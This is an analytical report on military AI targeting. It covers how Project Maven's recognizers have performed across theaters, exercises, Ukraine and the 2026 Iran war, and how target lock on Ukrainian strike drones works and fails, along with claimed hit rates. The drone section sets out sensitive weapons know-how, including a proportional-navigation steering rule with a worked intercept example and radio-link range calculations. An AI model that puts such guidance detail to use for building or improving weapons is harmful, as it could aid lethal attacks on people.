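| If "success" means | What falls from 70% to 30% | Could rarer targets alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Share of people and vehicles that the software finds | No |
| Precision | Share of its reports that are right | Yes, if targets were about five times rarer |
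| Correct classification | Share of the objects it finds that get the right label | No, unless the mix of objects changed |

Precision depends on the ratio of true to false reports. At 70 percent precision, the software makes 7 true reports for every 3 false ones, and at 30 percent it makes 3 for every 7, so the ratio falls by a factor of 5.4. If people and vehicles were 5.4 times rarer in the Philippine video, precision would drop from 70 to 30 percent even if the jungle made no difference. The reviewer's explanation fits a fall in detection probability better than a fall in precision, because rarer targets cannot lower detection probability.

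Jungle also hides people completely. If the testers counted people hidden under the trees, part of the fall in the score would reflect the limits of the video, which would have affected human analysts too. To separate this effect from that of the background, the team could have scored the same models on people walking through green fields in Afghanistan and along pale beaches in the Philippines. If the score fell in the fields and recovered on the beaches, the background would be the main cause. No such result is public.

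The models may also have differed between the two countries. Several companies supplied Maven's recognizers. Google's were among those used in Afghanistan, and another company maintained them after Google let its contract end in 2019. Shanahan had told OTH that algorithms would probably be obsolete or less useful after six months. The review's wording implies that the team took the same models from one country to the other, but it does not identify them.

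Despite these gaps, the two percentages are the best public evidence on Maven's early drone-video recognizers, because they appear to measure the same software in the same way in two places. The 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan was more than twice the rate in the Philippines, so performance in one theater was a poor guide to performance in the other. But the 70 percent is a field result, not a developmental test score, so the comparison does not show whether the software's first tests had overstated how well it would work in Afghanistan.

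## Maven in Army exercises, Ukraine and Iran

Maven's first recognizers searched drone video for people and vehicles. From 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the project's software to look for tanks in satellite images. In 2022 the corps helped put the software into use in Ukraine. Maven's most often quoted accuracy figures date from this period, but they became public through press reports that differ slightly.

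### From satellite image to rocket launcher

The corps developed its methods in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes the steps that participants practice. A satellite photographs an area, and a recognizer marks possible targets in the image on the screen of the Maven Smart System. An analyst confirms or rejects each mark. The staff discard anything that would not be a lawful target, rank the rest and choose a unit to attack each one. After the chain of command approves, the software sends the coordinates to that unit, which may be the crew of a HIMARS, a truck that launches guided rockets. Analysts later examine new images for damage.

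The rocket flies to the coordinates and does not look for a tank, so it cannot correct the mistake if an analyst has confirmed the wrong object. Manson told Hendrix that the system's developers had counted six points in the cycle where people were involved. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were taking over three of those points, and at a fourth a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike.

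A satellite image gives a recognizer less information than drone video does because it is a single still picture, so the software cannot use movement or check whether an object persists from frame to frame. If each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground, a tank hull 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide fills only 14 by 7 pixels. Wasserbly (2021) reported in *US Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' project aims to use AI, satellites for targeting* that the corps also used radar images.

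### What the exercises staged

The corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the test "did not go especially well" but does not describe what went wrong.

Later that year, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at the corps's base. A Marine missile system then hit it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Other accounts of the early exercises describe a decommissioned tank and an Army HIMARS, perhaps because they refer to a different trial. In both versions, the target was a single stationary object on a military range, and the organizers knew where it was.

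Armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys. In the exercise, the software's report of a tank counted as a success, but in war the same report would be a false alarm that wasted a missile. The staff had good reasons to use a cheap target, since they mainly wanted to test whether a report could get from the image to the launcher. Passing the target data took 743 minutes. Army Times reports that the corps later cut this to under a minute, an improvement in communications and procedure that gives little evidence of whether the software recognizes tanks.

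The fourth exercise, in October 2021, was much larger. Defense One (2021) reported beforehand that F-35 jets would drop two live bombs on range targets selected by the software, and that thousands of potential targets would be spread over ranges from Virginia to Georgia. Army Times' *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* reported that the corps scanned 7,200 kilometers (presumably square kilometers) across four states for simulated targets, but that bad weather prevented any live strikes. The article does not give the number of targets the software found or the number of false reports.

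Army publicity about later exercises has also focused on connecting units. Koester's *Modernization leaders use Scarlet Dragon exercise to continue Project Convergence campaign* (2023) presents that year's Scarlet Dragon as a continuation of Project Convergence, the Army's series of experiments in linking sensors to weapons, and gives no recognition results. The U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* describes a more recent exercise in which a HIMARS crew practiced loading its launcher onto a transport plane while receiving targeting data through the Maven Smart System. A crew can pass this kind of test even if the data don't describe a real target.

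Probasco writes that the exercises served as operational tests for the software. Ordinary soldiers did use it, practicing about every 90 days. But the developers took part and changed the software in response to the soldiers' feedback, whereas in an independent operational test they would never have seen the test data. The Scarlet Dragon exercises therefore helped improve the system but were a poor way to measure its performance.

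### What the 84, 60 and 30 percent figures measure

In 2024 Bloomberg published the best known comparison of Maven with people. According to York's summary in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024), soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven does so closer to 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snowy conditions.

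Other accounts differ. Air Force Times refers to "objects" instead of tanks, and says Maven's rate falls below 30 percent in adverse conditions "such as bad weather or poor visibility". It attributes the figures to Pentagon data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the figures come from tests and the people were analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts and that its success rate drops elsewhere.

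Together these accounts suggest that the corps or the Pentagon compared Maven with the corps's own analysts. They do not say who did the scoring, how many images were used, what share were taken by radar, or which version of the software was tested. No independent organization appears to have checked the result.

The 30 percent figure probably describes performance in snow. York names snow specifically, and Maven also had trouble with it in Ukraine. "Bad weather or poor visibility" looks like a looser paraphrase, since the same Air Force Times article also recast the Air Force's 2021 test as a result from "real conditions". Snow on the ground changes the background and may cover a parked tank, even under a clear sky. Falling snow and cloud can hide the tank completely from an optical satellite, although a radar satellite can still image the ground. A unit that applies the 30 percent figure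 to all bad weather might distrust the software in rain, for which no score is public.

The meaning of "correctly identify" is also unclear. If testers showed the software pictures that each contained a tank, the 60 percent is how often it correctly labeled objects that somebody had already found. If the software had to search whole scenes, the figure is closer to a detection probability. Neither measures how often the software labels a barn or a truck as a tank.

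The 84 and 60 percent figures compare people with software. They do not show that Maven did worse in the field than in testing, because no developmental test score for the same recognizer is public. If its developers had measured 90 percent before delivery, accuracy dropped sharply on the corps's images, but if they had measured 60 percent, the software did as well as expected and the corps accepted it because it was fast. If the DeepLearning.AI summary is right that the figures come from tests, 60 percent may itself be the test score, and the field result is missing.

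Maven's drop from identifying 60 percent of tanks correctly to 30 percent in snow is more informative because it seems to describe the same software in different conditions. But the published comparison doesn't include the analysts' score in snow. If their rate also halved, from 84 to 42 percent, the snow probably hid the tanks from everybody. If they still scored 80 percent, the images contained enough information to identify most of the tanks, and the software had failed to learn how to use it.

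The average also depends on how many of the test images showed snow. If a tenth of them did and Maven scored 30 percent on those, it must have scored about 63 percent on the rest to average 60. If a third did, it must have scored 75 percent on the rest. Commanders should therefore expect the software to score above 60 percent in a warm country and below it in a northern winter.

Soldiers in the corps gave Probasco's team a similar account without numbers. They noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, though it still worked, and they consulted the developers, who adjusted it.

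### Snow, wrecks and false reports in Ukraine

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US European Command set up a targeting cell with people from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Manson says in her interview with Bateman that the recognizers were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team collected more satellite images, had companies retrain the software overnight and used the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv as training material.

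The software was not ready for tanks even though the corps had been practicing with at least one since 2020. An inflatable tank in the open in North Carolina was evidently poor preparation for real tanks on snowy roads. This strongly suggests that success in exercises did not carry over to war, but without a score from either the exercises or the war, nobody outside the program can measure the difference.

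*Point, click, destroy* reports that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. The review does not describe how it chose them. If the project picked the highest scorers on a fixed set of images, their scores were probably somewhat too high, because some of 1,500 candidates will do well partly by luck. The chosen algorithms would then score lower on new images from Ukraine even if the weather and the tanks were the same.

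The recognizers also struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. From above, an intact tank shows a hull, a turret and usually a gun barrel. After an explosion throws the turret off, the hull has a dark hole in it, and the gun may lie several meters away. The software may fail to recognize the wreck as a tank, which misleads anyone counting Russian losses but does not harm targeting. Or it may report a working tank, and someone may fire a rocket at the wreck. The review does not specify which error was more common. Wrecks accumulate during a war, so this problem would have grown even if the recognizers stayed the same.

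Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after the Pentagon deployed it in Ukraine. In the radar tests of the 1990s, the SAIP classifier let through about 0.1 false objects per square kilometer, and in 2005 the Air Force's outside evaluators measured about 1 at a setting that found 90 percent of vehicles. Maven's rate is far higher, but the comparison is rough. The tests used radar images and a limited list of vehicles, while Maven drew on several sensors and may have been looking for many more kinds of object. Its incorrect detections may also include real vehicles with the wrong label. The review does not give the threshold or the share of real targets that Maven found.

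The harm from ten false reports per square kilometer depends on where the cell is searching. The table assumes that the software finds 60 percent of tanks in ordinary conditions and 30 percent in snow, and that snow does not change the number of false reports. The numbers of tanks are invented, and the 60 percent detection rate and the ten false reports may come from different versions of Maven.

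| Place searched | Area | Tanks present | Tanks reported | False reports | Precision | Precision in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column on a known road | 2 km² | 100 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Suspected assembly area | 10 km² | 50 | 30 | 100 | 23% | 13% |
| Open country | 100 km² | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 1% |

Such software would have been right most of the time on the road to Kyiv, but in open country its users would have had to discard about 33 wrong reports for each tank. At the same rate of 10 false reports per square kilometer, it would have produced 72,000 over the 7,200 square kilometers of the October 2021 exercise. If each took 30 seconds to check, a team of 20 would have needed 30 hours. Either the software did much better on the American images, or the corps used other information to narrow the search.

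The cell nevertheless passed a great deal of information to Ukraine. On one day in 2022, Maven found more than 260 potential targets. The Americans called them "points of interest", a term meant to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Manson says Ukraine sometimes attacked within seconds of an American find. David, in *Command & Deploy*, another review of her book, partly credits Maven for the effect of the HIMARS launchers that Ukraine received in the summer of 2022.

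The figure of 260 measures output, not accuracy, and no public account shows how many of those points turned out to be real or how many Ukraine hit. Analysts and other sources of intelligence had presumably removed many of the software's mistakes by then, so even a perfect record for the 260 points would show that the whole cell was precise, not that the recognizers were. York cites the New York Times for the judgment that Maven had mixed results in Ukraine, and for a remark by Lt. Gen. Christopher Donahue, then commander of the corps, that the war "became our laboratory". Manson told Hendrix that Maven was still not good enough there, but that Americans could argue internally that the Maven Smart System was "really, really helpful".

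### Twenty people for the work of 2,000

The strongest public claim for the Maven Smart System is Probasco's report that the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003.

This claim is compatible with the 60 percent figure because they describe different things. A recognizer is one of the sources that feed the platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites Manson's count of 179 data sources in use at US Central Command in 2024. Before such platforms, analysts collected information from terminals in different places, sometimes as printouts, and retyped it or carried it to the next office.

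CSIS also quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's founding chief, as saying that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that were true of all 2,000 people, eliminating the data gathering would leave enough work for 60, even without target recognition software. Cukor was speaking loosely and had built the system he was praising, but his figures show how a system can save many staff by moving data.

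Recognition can add to the saving even if the software is less accurate than a person. Suppose 20 analysts have an hour to find 100 tanks spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometers. If each can search 5 square kilometers an hour by eye, they cover a tenth of the area, which holds 10 tanks, and find 84 percent of them, or about 8. Now suppose the software searches the whole area, finds 60 tanks and raises one false alarm per square kilometer. The analysts can check all 1,060 reports in under half an hour at 30 seconds each. They end up with 60 tanks instead of 8, although the software misses a larger share of the tanks in the area it searches than they do.

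At ten false alarms per square kilometer, most of that advantage disappears. In an hour the analysts can check 2,400 of the 10,060 reports, and those will include about 14 tanks. The false alarm rate therefore affects the staff saving more than the difference between 60 and 84 percent does. It matters less where people can reject wrong reports at a glance, as they could in the search for Chinese missile sites.

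The comparison with 2003 also has weaknesses. Probasco does not define the "performance" that the corps matched, and leaves out details of a system still in use. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the corps's cell had practice targets. The staff counts may not cover the same people. The 2003 figure seems to include those who supported the cell, while the figure of 20 leaves out the imagery agency's staff and the engineers from at least 21 companies who worked on the software. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a much smaller baseline in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), saying that roughly 50 to 100 people had taken six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion. Planned and urgent strikes are different work, but a precise ratio is unreliable when the baseline could be 50 or 2,000 people.

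The sources also date the result differently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, perhaps because Probasco's team did its interviews then. The saving in staff is probably large, since the old process was laborious, but "a hundred times fewer people" should not be read as a measurement.

Army leaders hoped to use the system to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Twenty people, each deciding alone, would have 72 seconds per decision. If only 4 percent of the reports were real, analysts would have to dismiss 960 of the 1,000 while staying alert for the other 40.

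### Iran in 2026

The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven Smart System helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. By the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration was claiming 11,000 targets struck. The Pentagon and Palantir, the system's main contractor, declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

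No recognition score from Iran is public. The number of strikes is not a substitute, because some targets were fixed sites that American intelligence had listed before the war. Others may have been mobile launchers found in new images, for which a recognizer would matter a great deal, but the proportions are not public. Manson says that large language models, which Maven Smart System also uses, speed up the handling of targets but do not find them in images. GZERO Media (2026) cites her reporting that these models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the speed was eroding people's ability to cross-check.

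Recognizers may have done better in Iran than in Ukraine because Iran's bases are much less concealed than most positions on the Ukrainian front, but this is a guess based on the conditions. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That does not rule out an improvement in accuracy.

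### Old records at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times, more than 100 of them under 12. Commentators quickly asked whether Maven had mistaken the school for a military building.

The published evidence suggests a different kind of error, outdated targeting data. The school building stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Others reviewed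 the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery in use was seven years old.

A recognition error occurs when software gives the wrong label to what an image shows. The error at Minab was instead an outdated record. People had labeled the building as military when it was, and the label remained after it became a school. Even perfect recognition software would have given an outdated answer from a seven-year-old image. A recognizer trained on tanks and launchers would not have helped with a new image either, since a school and an office can have identical roofs. Better checking might have helped, because the school had its own website.

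In March 2026 members of Congress who had asked whether Maven identified the school were still waiting for an official explanation, and at the end of that month the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Former officials told reporters that people, not AI, were to blame. According to The Decoder's later account of what investigators found, the central failures were the unseen note and the unconnected systems, but it was still unclear whether Central Command had used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Maven Smart System may have displayed or ranked the outdated entry, so it could have played a part in the strike without any of its recognizers misreading an image.

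## How target lock works on a strike drone and where it fails

Maven's recognizers search for targets and leave people to decide what to do about them. With target lock, a pilot finds and marks a target through the drone's camera, and software then steers the drone into it. In 2005 the Air Force's scientific advisers judged this kind of steering well within reach, but twenty years later a Ukrainian drone manufacturer still described target lock on small drones as "raw".

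### Why strike drones need it

Most small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. One radio link carries the video to the pilot and another carries commands back. Reuters' *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* explains that jammers on vehicles and in trenches create a protective zone where the pilot loses control and misses. If the pilot marks the target from outside that zone, target-lock software can finish the flight without a link.

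Terrain also cuts the link. Over flat, open ground, radio contact reaches roughly as far as this formula allows, with heights in meters:

distance in km = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √drone height)

A pilot with an antenna 4 meters high can reach a drone flying at 100 meters up to about 49 kilometers away. A drone 20 kilometers away loses contact below about 8 meters, and a ridge or wood in the way cuts the link much earlier. If contact ends at 50 meters and the drone dives at 10 degrees, it still has about 290 meters to fly. A pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters that without the extra guidance his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away.

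Target lock is less useful against jammers placed farther forward, because the software cannot lock on to a target that the pilot never sees. In Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko's *Robot war is delayed*, a drone operator says that a jammed drone may never get as far as the target, though he found the guidance valuable behind hills and beyond the radio horizon. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a manufacturer's complaint that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets.

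### From a mark on the screen to a collision

The pilot places a marker on the target. With most modules the marker stays in the middle of the screen, so the pilot has to turn the whole drone to aim it. The module described in Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* lets the pilot move the marker while the drone flies straight ahead.

In the simplest trackers, the software then copies a small patch of the picture around the marker. In the next frame, it compares the patch's pixels with each place near the target's last position and takes the best match as the new position. The Army's thermal recognizers of the late 1980s also matched templates, but their templates came from pictures of other vehicles taken elsewhere. A tracker uses a picture of the target itself, taken moments earlier by the same camera, so it needs no training images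 and a new landscape affects it less than it affects a recognizer.

The software then converts the target's position in the image into an angle. Suppose the camera spreads 720 pixels evenly across a 120-degree view, or 6 pixels per degree. A target 60 pixels to the right of center is then 10 degrees to the right. Turning the drone 10 degrees also shifts the target by 60 pixels, so the software has to subtract the drone's rotation, which gyroscopes measure. The remainder is the rotation of the line of sight, the imaginary line from the drone to the target.

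The standard steering rule for homing weapons is proportional navigation:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5, and the turning rate is in radians per second. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer while its bearing stays the same, the two will collide. The drone tries to collide with its target by turning until the target's bearing stops changing.

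Suppose a drone flies at 20 meters per second straight toward a truck 300 meters away that is crossing its path at 10 meters per second. The line of sight turns at 10 / 300, or 0.033 radians (1.9 degrees) per second. With N = 3, the drone accelerates sideways at 3 × 20 × 0.033 = 2 meters per second squared. It keeps turning until it is aiming 30 degrees ahead of the truck, then flies straight to the collision.

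Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, so outsiders cannot easily check which guidance rule a module follows. A simple rule may only keep the drone pointed at the target. That works for a parked truck, but the drone lags behind a moving one and has to turn more and more sharply as it gets close.

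### A vehicle two pixels wide

The table shows how wide a vehicle 3 meters across appears to the illustrative camera and to one with six times as many pixels per degree. The last column assumes a speed of 20 meters per second.

| Distance | Width in the 720-pixel video | Width with six times the detail | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 2 pixels | 12 pixels | 25 s |
| 300 m | 3 pixels | 21 pixels | 15 s |
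| 100 m | 10 pixels | 62 pixels | 5 s |
| 20 m | 51 pixels | 309 pixels | 1 s |

At 500 meters the vehicle is a speck with no shape to match. Small tracking errors also disrupt the steering. At 30 frames a second, misplacing the target by one pixel between two frames makes the line of sight seem to turn at 5 degrees per second, more than twice the true rate for the crossing truck. The software can smooth out such errors by averaging over many frames, but it then reacts later when the truck brakes or turns.

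The illustrative values are close to those of a real product, Lumenier's LokSight. *LokSight Target Locking System* lists 720-pixel video and a 110-degree view, and says the system can lock on to a small vehicle up to 1,000 meters away. Without zoom, a vehicle at that distance would be about one pixel wide. But the camera's sensor has 16 million pixels, roughly six times as many across as the video, and Lumenier advertises a sixfold zoom without loss of detail. At full zoom the vehicle would be about 7 pixels wide, so the claim is conceivable. But the zoomed view is only about 18 degrees wide, so a gust that turned the drone 10 degrees would push a centered target out of the picture.

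### Following a target and recognizing one

A target-lock tracker follows whatever the pilot marked, whether a tank, a bunker or a bush, without recognizing what it is. With most of the modules on Ukrainian FPV drones, the pilot decides what the object is, and the Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own. An analyst says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators also choose the target before the drone pursues it.

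Some modules combine pixel tracking with target recognition. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that its software recognizes a target as it passes through shadows or tree lines, where software locked to a set of pixels would lose it. This helps the drone find its target again, but the software can also pick up the wrong truck in a convoy. Like other recognizers, it depends on its training images. Latent AI's *Latent field tactical suite* (2026) advertises a tracker for "any object, known or unknown" and contrasts it with trackers that lock to a class of object.

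The distances that makers advertise are hard to compare because makers seldom specify the camera, target or weather. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 meters. *The Fourth Law*, by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, gives 500 to 1,000 meters for the company's own drone, the Lupynis-10, which carries the same module. The table's figure for NORDA Dynamics has the weakest source, a blog (Defense & Aerospace Technology Report's *The Drone Revolution*, 2026).

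| Module or drone | Claimed distance | Vehicle 3 m wide in the illustrative video |
|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law, TFL-1 | 400–500 m | 2–3 pixels |
| The Fourth Law, Lupynis-10 with TFL-1 | 500–1,000 m | 1–2 pixels |
| Dwarf Engineering | 400–800 m at most | 1–3 pixels |
| Lumenier LokSight | up to 1,000 m | 1 pixel |
| NORDA Dynamics, "pixel lock" | up to 2,000 m | half a pixel |

No tracker could hold half a pixel, so the longest claims must assume a sharper camera, a narrower view or a much larger target.

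Some companies claim that their systems can recognize targets as well as track them. The Fourth Law's system can "precisely identify and categorise targets", according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025), although TFL-1 strikes a target that the operator has selected. Velhan lists a manual mode, an AI targeting mode and a neural-network mode for armored vehicles, so the software probably uses categories to hold a target rather than to choose one. AeroVironment advertises its American strike drone as able to detect and classify targets to aid the operator (*Red Dragon*), and Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026) sells target recognition and pixel lock in one package. In the boldest claim, an analyst quoted in France 24's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says the Hornet can recognize a Russian truck and select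 it as a target without a link to the pilot.

CSIS reports, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, that recognition range has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that FPV cameras were not good enough to recognize targets at 500 meters. Both claims could be right if the CSIS average includes larger drones with better cameras.

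### Where the lock fails

That manufacturer, whom Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko do not name, had been testing machine vision for almost two years. The Institute for the Study of War dates the account to May 2025. The manufacturer said target lock worked "mediocrely" for almost everyone and had not changed the course of the war. Soldiers often struggled to bring a quadcopter close enough to lock on, and the homing coped poorly with moving targets. Target lock worked normally on fixed-wing drones that fly long distances. The account includes no counts, but a company that sells drones has little to gain from criticizing a feature its customers want, and soldiers who have used the modules describe the same faults.

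Target lock can first fail when the pilot marks the target. The pilot has to mark it on the transmitted video before jamming or terrain cuts it off, while the target is still far away and small. Waiting gives the software more pixels but risks losing the link. Video delay also makes marking harder. If the video arrives 0.15 seconds late while the drone is turning at 20 degrees a second, the target has moved 18 pixels by the time the pilot sees it. At 300 meters the vehicle is only 3 pixels wide, so unless the software corrects for the delay, it stores an image of the field instead of the vehicle. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology cluster, told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that poor cameras kept machine vision from capturing objects correctly. Dwarf Engineering's movable marker should help because the drone doesn't have to turn while the pilot aims.

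Low contrast makes the patch unreliable for tracking. If a vehicle is 5 units darker than the grass and the camera's random noise is 10 units per pixel, averaging over the vehicle's 4 pixels at 500 meters leaves 5 units of noise, as much as the difference in brightness. At 100 meters, where the vehicle covers 100 pixels, averaging leaves 1 unit. Camouflage reduces the brightness difference further. Igor Raikov, a platoon commander in the Khartiia brigade, said that the Russians now hid so well that only a person could identify and "capture" such a target.

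Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the same brigade, reported similar trouble in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025). Trees confused the software, and it mistook puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. Mistaking a puddle for a vehicle is a recognition error, since a plain tracker does not label anything. Volkov found the systems most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. In one attack near Kharkiv, his team switched the software on only after a first drone had hit the vehicle.

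Shadow, smoke and branches change or hide the pixels that the tracker is trying to match. If it keeps the old image patch, it may find no match, but if it keeps updating the patch, it may copy a branch and stay on it after the truck has driven on. A program can detect a sudden drop in the match and wait for the target to reappear, but in ten seconds the crossing truck would travel 100 meters. The Fourth Law uses recognition to try to solve this problem, though most of the evidence that it works comes from the company and its customers.

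Moving vehicles combine several of these difficulties. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th brigade, said the targeting system his unit tested did not handle "a vehicle driving through uneven terrain" well. As a vehicle bounces and turns, the camera sees a different side of it, and the vehicle changes course before a smoothed estimate of its path can catch up. The Fourth Law's module may do better. A soldier in an early trial said it tracked a moving target from 400 meters, but Velhan does not give the target's speed or the terrain it crossed.

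The target also grows on the screen as the drone approaches, which causes a different error. It becomes five times wider between 500 and 100 meters, and five times wider again by 20 meters, so the software has to keep enlarging and replacing its patch. If each replacement shifted the patch by a twentieth of a pixel in the same direction, the patch would be 15 pixels off after ten seconds, which at 100 meters is one and a half vehicle widths. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armored vehicle and then hit a pile of debris, though the cause is unclear.

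A drone that stays locked on the vehicle may still hit the wrong part of it. Brave1 listed as one of the technology's drawbacks that the pilot cannot aim at a particular spot, such as a weak point on a tank. At 500 meters the whole tank is only a few pixels wide, so the pilot cannot mark a separate spot on it. The pilot could correct the aim later in the flight only if the link survived.

The drone's small processor limits the possible fixes. At 30 frames a second, it has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Lumenier's full sensor image has almost 40 times as many pixels as its video, so a cheap chip would have to examine a small part of each image or skip frames. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on inexpensive chips. The Fourth Law's module costs about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent. A better camera and computer could fix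 many of the long-range failures, but they would raise the price of a weapon that is used only once.

Poor installation can also make a module fail. If the software assumes a 110-degree lens and the drone has a 120-degree one, it calculates a 10-degree turn as about 9.2 degrees and attributes the rest to movement of the target. Engineers may need a long time to integrate and calibrate a module for each new drone model because components and dimensions differ, according to Mezha. The head of Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian developer, said in Euromaidan Press that in 2024 a company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and that units that configured them poorly lost interest in the technology. He sells a rival product, but the chief engineer of the drone maker General Cherry also told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that pilots needed extra training.

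### What a range trial leaves out

Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko write that Ukrainian drones with machine vision perform excellently on the training ground but give mixed results in battle. They don't publish scores comparing the two, but descriptions of demonstrations suggest why the results differ. Militarnyi's *Dwarf Engineering Presents Narsil Drone Homing Module* describes a 2025 demonstration in which the company's drones first flew to a selected point at a steady height, guided only by the camera, and then switched to a mode for refining the aim. In another trial, described by the Kyiv Independent, a reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from every side and sent the pictures to a strike drone, which had to find the car.

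Such a trial tests whether the software can track the target as it grows larger in the image, whether the steering works on that particular drone, and whether the processor can keep up. A factory check can establish less, perhaps only that the module starts, stays locked on its mark in a moving picture and sends commands to the flight controller.

On a range, the pilot usually has a clear video link and knows roughly where the target is, and the target stands in the open with nobody driving it between trees to escape. A trial there is therefore unlikely to show a pilot marking the wrong pixels on a jammed screen, a lock sliding from a camouflaged truck to a bush, or smoke covering the target halfway through the dive. The maker's own team may also have fitted the module and trained the pilots, which hides mistakes that a frontline workshop would make. Switching off the radio after the lock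 tests whether the drone can finish alone, but not whether the pilot could have locked on under jamming.

Weather can disrupt this control. In the trial with the civilian car, light rain blurred the strike drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the car. That drone was navigating from stored pictures, which is harder than following a target already on the screen, but a blurred lens would hamper a tracker too, and an FPV drone 25 seconds from impact would have no time to recover.

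A trial that begins with a successful lock also leaves out every flight that never gets one. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 pilots lock on, and the software guides 32 of those drones to the target. The trial's success rate would be 80 percent, but only 32 of the 100 drones launched would have hit their targets.

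## Claimed and reported hit rates of target-lock drones in Ukraine

Published hit rates for target-lock drones in Ukraine range from about a third to 100 percent, and most come without the number of flights or a definition of a hit.

### Claims and field reports

Most of these figures come from secondhand reports. Euromaidan Press summarizes a *Forbes* article by the technology journalist David Hambling. DroneXL (2026) describes a sales pamphlet that a New York Times reporter obtained. The pamphlet advertises the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Velhan, summarizing Le Monde, gives a trial result and a combat result for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module. CSIS and Air Force Times conducted their own interviews with soldiers, officials or manufacturers.

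| Result | System | Who gave it | Date | Counted out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% hits | Unnamed Ukrainian modules | Developers | March 2025 | Not stated | Euromaidan Press |
| Over 70% direct hits | Bumblebee | Seller's pamphlet | January 2026 | Not stated | DroneXL |
| 70–80% success, against 10–20% without | Various modules | Officials and manufacturers | March 2025 | Not stated | CSIS |
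| 10 hits | TFL-1 | Frontline unit's trial | November 2025 | 10 launches | Velhan |
| About 10 hits | TFL-1 | Pilot in the Nemesis brigade | November 2025 | 20 combat strikes | Velhan |
| "Quite inconclusive" | Unnamed module | National Guard commander | March 2025 | "A couple of" tests | Euromaidan Press |
| Fewer than half captured | Automatic targeting | Director of a drone company | March 2026 | Targets, not flights | Air Force Times |

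In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80 percent. Eight months later, developers claimed to have achieved that rate. They may have measured it in the meantime, but Euromaidan Press neither names them nor gives the number of flights.

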